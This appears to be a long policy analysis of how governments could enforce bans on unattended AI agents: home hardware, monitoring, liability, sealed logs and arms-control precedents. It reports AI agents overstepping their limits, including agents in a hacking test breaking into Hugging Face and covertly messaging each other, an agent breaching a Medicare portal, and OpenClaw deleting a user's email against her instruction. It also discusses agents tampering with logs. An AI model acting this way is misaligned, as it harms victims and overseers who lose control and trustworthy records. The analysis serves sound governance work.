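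Most people who run models on their own hardware probably have nothing to hide. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists private hosting among the benefits of open-weight models, because no data goes back to the developer. NVIDIA's product page for the GeForce RTX 5090, its top gaming card, advertises AI that runs "fully private" on a home PC. AISI is also concerned about this privacy, because nobody can withdraw a released model or monitor the copies on private systems. Ansari based his ratings of monitoring tools on commercial providers, and treats home computers as a gap in the tools' coverage.

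### Which models fit on which machines

The main obstacle at home is memory. To run at a useful speed, a model's weights have to fit in memory that the chip can read quickly. The amount needed is

memory in GB = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often release models with 16 bits per weight, and users compress them to about four, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits, 30 billion weights take up 15 GB and 120 billion take up 60 GB. Real files are a little larger. The AI Bench, a hardware guide, lists one model with 30 billion weights at 17 GB.

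| Weights | Memory at 4 bits | A machine that can hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 15 GB | One used RTX 3090 gaming card (24 GB) |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Two RTX 3090s (48 GB) |
| 120 billion | 60 GB | Two RTX 5090s (64 GB), or a Mac Studio with the M3 Ultra chip (96 GB or more) |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with eight H100s (640 GB) |

The model also needs working memory for all the text it has processed so far. A typical model with 32 billion weights needs roughly a quarter of a megabyte per token, so a record of 32,000 tokens takes about 8 GB. Together with 16 GB of weights, that fills the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 3090. When ComputingForGeeks tested such a model in October 2026, the 3090 ran it well with short texts but couldn't load it with room for 32,000 tokens, while the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB, could. An agent's record grows with every action, so scaffolding on a small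 machine has to summarise or discard old material sooner.

Speed is less of a problem. The contractor's agent wrote about two million tokens on Wednesday night. ComputingForGeeks measured 38.9 tokens per second on the 3090 and 74.5 on the 5090. If the agent started at 10 p.m., the 3090 would finish a little after noon and the 5090 at about 5:30 a.m. Reading files and handling a long record would add to both times.

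Larger models cost much more to run at home. The AI Bench describes a computer with two RTX 5090s that runs a model with 122 billion weights and cost about $8,500 to build in June 2026. It estimates that the machine would take about 42 months to pay for itself compared with a $200 monthly subscription to a stronger model. People who buy one presumably care more about privacy or control than about saving money.

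### How far behind are the models people can run at home?

The best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card lag further behind. Reports that open models have nearly caught up usually concern the large ones, which need a server.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the strongest open-weight models had been four months behind the strongest closed models since January, based on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In April, for example, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, and GPT-5.5, released three days later, scored 158.2.

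Other estimates are less favourable to open models. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. This may be because developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. According to the post, however, private testers often use outside hosting companies, which may run open models badly and make the gap look larger than it is.

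AISI's comparison is more useful for judging danger, because it measured hacking. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it had few such networks, and none had active defenders. It also couldn't tell whether the models got stuck because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Only the second explanation would mean the models were less capable of working alone.

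The gap may not be closing steadily. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025, so the later figure of four to seven months suggested that it was narrowing. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, after the release of GLM-5.3. The two organisations used different tests, so the difference may not be a real change.

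Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models running on a single gaming card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers often optimise small models for particular tests. In Epoch's May 2026 figures, a hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights, which would take 17.5 GB if compressed to four bits per weight, scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so the lag was probably at least ten months. These scores are uncertain by several points, and compressing the model to fit a home card might lower its score.

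Small models are improving quickly, though. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released six months before that Qwen model, had more than three times as many weights and scored only 140.8. Ahmad Osman, who founded a local-AI company and so has a commercial interest in being right, predicts in *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2 around the end of 2027. Even if he is right, a home card would be nearly two years behind the closed models it matched on AISI's short hacking tasks.

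### OpenClaw and the location of the model

OpenClaw, a free agent program, runs on its user's own computer. According to Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, it spread rapidly after its release in November 2025. It can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web and send messages through apps such as WhatsApp. It can also act without a new instruction, and some developers leave it fixing code while they are away from their desks.

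People who run OpenClaw at home can still use a model that runs elsewhere. If they enter a key for a rented model, the provider receives every request. If they connect OpenClaw to a model on the same machine, no provider receives anything. The program's configuration file stores keys for outside services, which is consistent with many people renting their models, although the keys could also be for other services. Nobody seems to know how many users choose each option. If nearly all of them rent, a government could reach most OpenClaw agents through a few providers without accessing anyone's computer.

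Agents are also hard to count. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that an OpenClaw user built with OpenClaw, had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week, but one person can register many. Some people don't know they have an agent on their computer. In early 2026 an attacker tampered with an update to Cline, a coding assistant, so that it installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. A law that punished people for having a forbidden agent would need an exception for these victims.

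The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Anyone who visited one could read months of private messages and attachments from every service connected to the agent. An official who inspected the same records to check whether a person had supervised the agent could also read those messages and attachments.

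An owner's instructions may not match what the agent does. Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told the agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting. It began deleting her email anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. An inspector who read only her instructions would have concluded that she approved each action.

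### Searching every computer

A government could require monitoring software on every computer to find forbidden agents running on home computers. The simplest version would look for files whose fingerprints match known models, but fine-tuning a model or compressing it differently changes its fingerprint. The software could instead look for hours of heavy graphics chip use, but video games cause that too.

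To find agents reliably, the software would have to examine which programs were running, what they sent to the model and what they did with the answers. It would have to do this continuously, including on the computers of people who had never used an agent, and would have access to their letters, photographs and medical records. It would still miss anyone who removed it or kept a second computer offline until needed. Even Scher and colleagues, who want to restrict AI research, think such monitoring would be wrong, and courts might not allow it.

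Limits built into new chips would be much less intrusive. Manufacturers could sell gaming cards with less memory, or prevent several cards from working together, without inspecting buyers. But a single card can already run a usable agent, and cards people own now would keep working. A chip also can't block agents while still allowing chatbots, because it does the same arithmetic for both. A memory limit low enough to stop agents would also stop private chatbots, and it would have to be lowered further as small models improved.

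### Checks where agents act

An agent that never affects anything outside its owner's computer can't do much harm to other people. Governments could therefore leave the computer alone and place checks at the websites, banks and company networks that the agent has to use.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would create something like this for large websites. He published a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, explains that platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to provide a separate entrance for agents that act for a user. The company behind each agent would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. It would also have to keep real-time records of the agent's actions and make them available to the user.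 Agents would have to make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

If the bookkeeper used a registered agent to order printer paper, the shop, which would know about the order anyway, would also learn which agent placed it and what she had authorised the agent to do. The government would hold a register of companies and wouldn't routinely need to see her purchases. This is much less intrusive than searching her computer.

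The bill would do little about the contractor's home-made agent, however. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that it assumes people get their agents from outside providers, and doesn't deal with an agent that controls the user's browser and acts as the user. The contractor's agent could log in with his password. To stop that, a shop would have to guess which visitors are agents from clicks and timing, as Xu and Li's classifiers did, or make every visitor prove that a person was present. Either approach would affect many customers who have no agent. The bill's main purpose is to give people the right to use agents of their choice on large platforms, so it isn't meant as a ban.

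Without knowing anything about AI, a bank could hold any large or unusual payment until the account holder confirms it on a separate device. The bank already sees the payment, so the check exposes almost nothing new, and it works whether the agent runs at home or in a data centre. But the account holder might confirm without reading, and the check wouldn't stop an agent from sending threatening emails or breaking into computers.

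For company networks, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler have proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) first reported. According to a press release from Gottheimer's office, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write standards that help organisations keep a continuous inventory of agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, watch them in real time and cut off their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents, while other organisations would get guidance.

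The bill's standards concern organisations' own networks, so Gottheimer exaggerates when he says, according to IANS, that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". The standards might help a hospital find an agent that an employee had installed on a work computer. They wouldn't reveal one on the employee's home computer unless it connected to the hospital, and even then the hospital might see only an ordinary login.

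A company that followed the standards closely could learn a lot about its employees. To detect data theft or an agent exceeding its limits, it has to watch what programs send and which files they open, and some of that activity will be the employees' own. But the company already runs the network and is responsible for its security, and the government wouldn't need a copy of the records. Several of the bill's supporters, including Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, sell security products, so their support is weak evidence that the checks would work.

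| Where the check happens | Who is affected | What it exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every computer | Everyone who owns one | Files, programs and messages | Computers without the software |
| New gaming cards | Buyers, including people who don't use AI | Almost nothing | Cards already sold |
| Large websites | Customers, especially if all must prove they are human | Agent's identity and permissions | Agents that use the owner's login |
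| Banks | Customers making unusual payments | Little beyond the payment | Harm that involves no payment |
| Company networks | Employees and contractors | Activity on work systems | Agents used only at home |

The checks at websites, banks and workplaces seem worth having whether or not autonomy is illegal. But they can't enforce a general ban, because they detect only particular actions, and an agent may work alone all night without taking any of them.

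### What a compute cap can ignore

Inspectors enforcing a compute cap need none of these checks and can leave home computers alone as long as the cap's threshold stays high. The contractor's night of work on a model with 32 billion weights takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, not counting the compute used to read input. His computer would have to repeat that work nearly eight million times to use as much compute as one training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

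Banning AI autonomy would also require a larger hardware register than capping training compute. A register of machines that can run agents would have to include gaming cards with 24 GB of memory, about a fiftieth of MIRI's 1,280 GB limit. It would also have to include servers with eight H100s, which can hold a trillion-weight model but would not have to be registered under MIRI's rule.

The cap has this advantage partly because it does less. It limits the training of models that might later reach home computers, but it doesn't make the contractor's agent illegal or remove models that people have already downloaded. If better algorithms forced governments to lower the threshold to a few chips, inspectors enforcing the cap would face the same unpleasant choice about searching homes.

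### Whether home agents matter

A supporter of an autonomy ban could reply that home agents are too weak and too few to worry about, so inspectors should concentrate on companies. The main incidents of 2026 give this some support. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems. Krebs on Security reports Amazon's account of another attack, in which a hacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries. In both cases, AI companies ran the models and could have kept records for inspectors.

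The weakness of home models protects people only for a while. If closed models become dangerous when running unsupervised, the estimates above suggest that large open models could follow within about four to eight months, and models that run on home graphics cards perhaps one to two years after the closed ones. Some open models are already worrying. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. GLM-5.3 is probably too large for a gaming card, but a criminal group could buy or rent a server to run it.

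That delay might never end if a compute cap kept all developers below the dangerous level, or if developers stopped releasing the weights of strong models. An autonomy ban alone would do neither, so companies could keep training more capable models as long as nobody ran them unattended. Once similar weights became public, the ban would depend on nobody running them unattended at home.

A ban could also increase the number of agents run at home. Today a rented model is usually stronger and often cheaper, so most people have little reason to buy their own hardware. If providers began stopping agents after 100 actions, the contractor would have a good reason to buy a used gaming card. The people who most wanted unattended agents would probably switch first, including those with something to hide. Ansari cites a similar argument, that restricting access to open-weight models without controlling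 hardware merely moves the risk elsewhere.

The case for searching home computers depends on how much harm a single hidden agent could do. Even a million agents may not justify searches if the worst each is likely to do is lose a firm's invoices, but a few hundred would be too many if any one of them could cause the kind of disaster that Bengio and colleagues fear. Home models in late 2026 seem much closer to the first case. For now, a government could reasonably enforce its ban at companies and investigate owners of home computers only when an agent does damage.

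## Liability and investigation after an incident

A government could wait for damage before investigating any agent, whether it runs on a home computer or elsewhere. Nobody would routinely check customers' identities, read their logs or ask whether they approved each action. People who ran agents would be liable for any harm, and investigators would open records only after an incident. The government could use this approach to enforce an autonomy ban, or it could drop the ban and rely on liability alone.

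Far fewer people would have their sessions read if investigators acted only after serious incidents. Suppose, as before, that people run 100 million agent sessions a day. If investigators read 100 sessions for each of 1,000 serious incidents a year, they would read 100,000 of the year's 36.5 billion sessions, or one in 365,000. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 100,000 lawful sessions every day.

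Legislators would also have less trouble defining autonomy. They wouldn't have to decide in advance whether every report-writing or trading program counts as autonomous, because a judge would consider only what one agent did and who allowed it to.

Investigation after an incident doesn't suit a compute cap, because a developer who secretly exceeds the cap harms nobody at the time and so leaves no victim to complain. When an agent breaks into a company, the company has a reason to complain, and there are usually some records. For harms of this kind, a rule about agents could well be less intrusive than a rule about compute.

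### From a report to a penalty

Suppose the contractor's overnight agent finds a supplier's password in an old file, logs in to check a price, and mistakenly cancels orders worth $60,000. The authorities could respond in five steps:

1. The supplier reports the loss. The contractor has to report it too, if the law makes operators do so.
2. An official orders the supplier, the contractor and the inference provider to preserve their records.
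3. Investigators trace the login to the contractor by comparing the supplier's records with the provider's.
4. They read the log of that night's work to learn what the agent did and whether anyone was watching.
5. A court makes the contractor pay compensation, and fines him if he broke a rule.

The investigators see one firm's invoices for one night. But they can't start until somebody notices the loss, and if that takes too long, the logs may be gone before anyone orders them preserved.

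### What the victim has to prove

Under fault-based liability, the supplier has to show that the contractor was careless, perhaps because a careful person would have left the approval setting on. Under strict liability, the supplier only has to show that the contractor's agent caused the loss. American courts already apply strict liability to activities that are uncommon and remain very risky even when people take care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil cites blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and argues for treating the development of the most advanced AI similarly.

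Strict liability also makes the investigation less intrusive. To prove fault, the supplier's lawyers would want to know how the contractor usually supervised his agents, which warnings he had ignored and whether he read what he approved. Under strict liability, a court can decide the case without most of this information.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes strict liability only for systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable. Liability would be "joint and several", so a victim could recover full damages from any one of the responsible companies, which would then divide the cost among themselves. The scheme covers those who create or host a model but not its end users, so the supplier would sue the developer and the provider under this rule and could sue the contractor, if at all, only under ordinary law. Because Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines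 that barely affect large companies, he also wants executives to be personally liable, with criminal penalties in some cases.

A developer could escape strict liability by proving that its system is weak, narrow, passive, small in terms of compute, or safe and controllable enough. Within this safe harbour, as Aguirre calls it, the developer would face only fault-based liability. Developers would have to produce the evidence themselves, so a government wouldn't need to look for it. But if a developer qualifies because its model is passive, and a customer then adds scaffolding that runs it in a loop, a court would have to decide whether the developer is still protected.

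*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a different design, modeled on the rules for nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for a defined class of critical incidents, and its liability would be strict but capped. The cap would keep the risk insurable, and having a single defendant would reduce litigation. Because customers would not be liable, investigators would have little reason to examine their affairs. The drawback is that a customer who switched off every safeguard would pay nothing.

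Liability can include criminal penalties as well as compensation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) compares an agent that escapes its developer's control to a chemical that leaks into a river, and argues for criminal offences that need no proof of intent or negligence. It acknowledges the objection that the threat of conviction may not make AI systems much safer, because developers are already trying to make them safe.

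### Paying in advance for a disaster

No court can make a company pay for a disaster that bankrupts it or kills the people who would have sued. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He proposes adding punitive damages to smaller cases that reach court, so that companies pay for the larger risk while they still can.

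To see how this works, take a company worth $100 billion that is about to release a model. The numbers are invented.

| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm | What the company expects to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident | 1 in 100 | $50 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | $10 trillion | $100 million | $1 million |

The release causes $100.5 million of expected harm, but the company expects to pay only $1.5 million, because in a catastrophe it can lose no more than it has. Suppose a $20 million precaution would halve both risks. It would prevent about $50 million of expected harm, but would save the company only $0.75 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't take it.

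To close the $99 million gap through the serious incident, which has a one-in-100 chance of happening, a court would set punitive damages at $99 million ÷ 0.01, or $9.9 billion. The company could pay that. It would then expect to pay $100.5 million in total, and taking the precaution would save it about $50 million, so it would have an incentive to do so before any incident occurs.

The size of the punitive damages depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the chance is one in 10,000, the damages should be $99 billion, and if it is one in a million, $990 million. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that courts and juries would have to estimate how closely a small harm is related to a catastrophe, that suitable small harms may be hard to find, and that companies would get only a noisy signal about how careful to be. Such damages would also be unprecedented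 and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The paper instead proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, with prices based on risk.

Weil's scheme could also reward the wrong precautions. Suppose the company could spend $5 million to halve the chance of a serious incident without affecting the chance of a catastrophe. This would save it nearly $50 million in expected payments while preventing only $0.25 million of harm. In a discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might eliminate the warning shots without doing much about the catastrophe. He would therefore limit heavy punitive damages to cases where preventing the smaller harm also tends to reduce the larger risk. That principle seems right, but to apply it, a jury would need to understand the causes of a catastrophe that has never happened.

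American law falls short of this. According to the same post, victims generally have to prove negligence, and punitive damages are tightly limited. Weil has since proposed compulsory insurance as well, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes. Insurance makes it more likely that somebody can pay for the harm. But an insurer would probably want to inspect the developer, and perhaps its customers, before setting a price, so private insurers could bring back some routine monitoring.

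### What happened in 2026

Three sets of incidents show how investigation works when the operator is a large, identifiable company. In the best-documented set, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July while taking a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, when its software detected suspicious patterns in the company's security data. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had reported the attack to the police but didn't know which model was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

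On 19 July, OpenAI traced an alert about unusual activity on its own systems to its agents. The next day it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in somebody else's account on a third company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. It had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. Each company needed the other's records to make the connection so quickly.

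Investigators had unusually good records of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later forensic report in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents left on a rented machine, and matched them with logs from its own platform. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked Hugging Face's first attempts at analysis because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. OpenAI also had the agents' written reasoning.

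But OpenAI had failed to use its records in time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and leave messages for other agents. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, which they decided not to stop. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal server. They fixed the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

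OpenAI invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings OpenAI had missed in May, June and early July. An official investigator would need the power to choose which dates to examine.

The Medicare case went much more slowly. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra) and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to trace what followed.

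OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of billions of past training and test runs, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
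|---|---|---|
| Who noticed first | The victim | OpenAI |
| Time before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | Up to 55 days |
| Time before OpenAI then told the victim | Less than a day | At least 29 days |
| Records that showed what happened | Both companies' logs, and logs on a rented machine | Mainly OpenAI's records of its runs |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. The Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Unless the portal kept good logs, Australia has to rely on evidence that OpenAI selects. A lawsuit might achieve little, since most of the loss Australia could prove may be the cost of the investigation. The punitive damages Weil proposes are meant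 for cases like this, where the compensation is small but the same failure could have done much more harm.

Anthropic's breaches also took months to become public. Anadolu Agency reports that on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. In each of these cases, the operator was a company that had kept records, could afford to pay and eventually came forward. Investigators can't expect that of most people who run agents, and certainly not of criminals.

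### Deadlines for reporting

A legal deadline might have shortened some of these delays. California requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

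All these deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that never reviews its old logs may never have to report one. In the Medicare case, the deadlines could have shortened the 29 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, but not the 55 days before that.

The Medicare breach might not have been a reportable incident under California's definition, which mostly concerns death, injury and catastrophic risk, because the agent seems to have hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade control, except in tests designed to provoke this. The Hugging Face attack arose in a test of hacking, not of deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exception applies. The reports also go to regulators, so OpenAI could have told California everything without telling Australia.

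Regulators also need enough staff to investigate incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand corrections from developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), the Commission's AI Office has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety. METR and Redwood's analysis of one week of the Hugging Face incident is 91 pages long, so an office of that size could probably handle only a few such cases at once.

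### When investigation comes too late

Investigators can use only the logs that someone kept. OpenAI was able to find the Medicare breach up to 55 days later because it had stored its own research runs. If a customer had been running the agent, OpenAI's default abuse-monitoring log would have expired after 30 days, on about 18 July. A customer with zero retention would have left even fewer records.

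A victim can't recover money from someone who has none or whom investigators can't identify. The Hugging Face attackers used leaked passwords and other people's accounts. If they had belonged to a criminal group instead of a company that came forward, investigators might have traced the attack no further than a rented machine. An agent on a home computer can be just as hard to trace.

Hugging Face could replace its stolen passwords and rebuild its servers, but no comparable repair would be possible after an agent helped to release a dangerous virus or people lost control of a superhuman system. Weil replies that the prospect of liability would make companies careful beforehand. His 2024 paper, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects other scholars' view that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives. But an expected cost of $100 million may not deter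 a company that doubts the danger, or that thinks it will go bankrupt anyway if it loses the race.

Aguirre recommends liability mainly because governments can adopt it quickly. He thinks preventing large-scale risks to the public instead requires regulators who can refuse a licence before a company builds or releases a system. He would also let judges halt dangerous training or use before anyone is hurt. But judges would need evidence of the danger, which someone would have to collect before any harm occurred.

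### Logs that stay sealed until there is cause

To prevent logs from being missing after an incident, a government could require operators to keep them without letting anyone read them routinely, as with aircraft flight recorders. Each operator would encrypt a log of its agents' actions and approvals, store it for perhaps two years, and send the regulator only a daily cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that the regulator could detect any later changes. After an incident, an independent judge could allow investigators to decrypt the logs from the relevant hours.

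This would take little storage. The two million tokens that the contractor's agent wrote on Wednesday night are about 8 MB of plain text, so a year of such nights would need about 3 GB, not counting the files the agent read. A fingerprint is only 32 bytes.

A matching fingerprint wouldn't prove that the log was complete or truthful when the operator sealed it. The contractor's software could still fake his approvals or leave out a job. The victim's records would provide some protection, as they did at Hugging Face, because they might contradict a false log. Agents could also tamper with the log. By 19 July OpenAI's agents had administrator access to one of its research clusters, so an operator would be wise to store the log on a machine that its agents can't reach.

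Customers would still lose some privacy, because providers would have to keep records that they now delete. Thieves could steal those records, and a later government might open them for other reasons. A bookkeeper could no longer choose zero retention to protect her clients. Even so, a sealed log that nobody opens exposes much less than one that a provider's software searches every day. If a single agent can do only limited harm, keeping sealed logs and opening them only after an incident seems the best way to enforce rules on autonomy.

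### Inspections at another country's request

A government that suspects a foreign company or another government can't simply order it to open its logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides a model for such cases. Any member state can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

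The inspected state can protect its secrets through what the treaty calls managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. It may also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. This delay is tolerable for chemicals, which can leave traces for a long time, but an operator could delete a log in seconds. If the operator had already sent the log's daily fingerprints abroad, the inspectors would at least know that something was missing.

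No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap could base a request on a satellite image of an undeclared data centre, but a forbidden agent may leave no such evidence. Australia had no reason to suspect OpenAI before the email of 10 September, so it would not have known to request an inspection.

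## What courts and past inspection regimes allow

The chemical weapons treaty is unusual because states rarely agree to let foreign inspectors look for weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse mainly because the information inspectors need to catch a cheat may also help an enemy attack a state that is keeping its word.

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide serious weapons work. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself, not a weapons programme. He lived in the palaces, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

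Coe and Vaynman also model the bargain mathematically. In each period, a state that cheats succeeds with probability λ. If it hasn't yet succeeded, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out a discount for later payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

where S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the cheat gains by succeeding, and k is the cost of trying. Take invented values of 10 for S, 60 for G and 1 for k. If λ is 0.1, the deal holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 44%. If λ is 0.2, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheat expects to gain 11 and can lose at most 10. Inspections raise τ, but they may also give the inspecting side such an advantage in a later conflict that the other side refuses them.

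Slow projects are therefore much easier to limit. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open where spies could see it. A large data centre also takes a long time to build, although its owner could then finish a forbidden training run in days or weeks. The contractor, by contrast, can turn off his agent's approval setting in a second. One unattended agent would hardly shift the balance of power between states, but a government could switch on thousands just as quickly.

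### Why some technologies resist agreements

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They compared how easily inspectors can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is used in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two versions look alike, and a closer look exposes more secrets when the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy. Vaynman and Volpe expect agreements to fail when both conditions hold, a combination they call the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since about 1970, space technology. Biological weapons are the only weapons in this group with a treaty of the kind they studied.

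The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show the problem. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans couldn't find an acceptable way to prove it wasn't one. An AI agent with the password to a billing system is similar, because the same model and permissions let it fix or wreck the system.

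Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to fail because any sign of a system's purpose would be buried in its source code, which states won't show each other. They suggest regulating behaviour by its observable effects instead, but accept that governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Agents' purposes are just as hard to verify, so the theory favours investigating agents after an incident over banning anyone from building or running them.

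Chips are harder to classify. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, but expected most of the technologies they excluded to be hard to distinguish and widely used as well. If that applies to AI chips, a compute cap would be harder to achieve. But inspectors can tell AI chips from other chips, and the largest clusters are hard to hide. A limit on chip ownership therefore resembles limits on warships, which are widely used but easy to recognise. Agreements on such weapons relied on spying or inspections with restricted access.

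A cap on training runs is less favourable to inspection, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work. Nuclear plants can also do both, and states accepted intrusive inspections of them. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted these inspections because nuclear plants are isolated from most other activity. A data centre, by contrast, may hold the work of hospitals, banks and an army.

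States can sometimes make a forbidden technology easier to recognise. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed on limits in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on military and space rockets becoming easier to tell apart, as military missiles moved into silos while space rockets grew larger and stayed on open launch pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, the slow cables that Scher and colleagues want for inference chips may help inspectors more than better sensors would.

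### Counting missiles

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the counting worked. Each missile had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its factory. American inspectors could visit a base at short notice, choose one missile and count its warheads. The Russians could cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors could still count them.

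The negotiators also chose rules they could check. They counted each bomber as one warhead, even though it could carry 16 to 20, because both sides normally kept the bombs in storage and an inspector would have found none on board. A FLOP limit is a similar compromise because it replaces what governments care about with something they can count.

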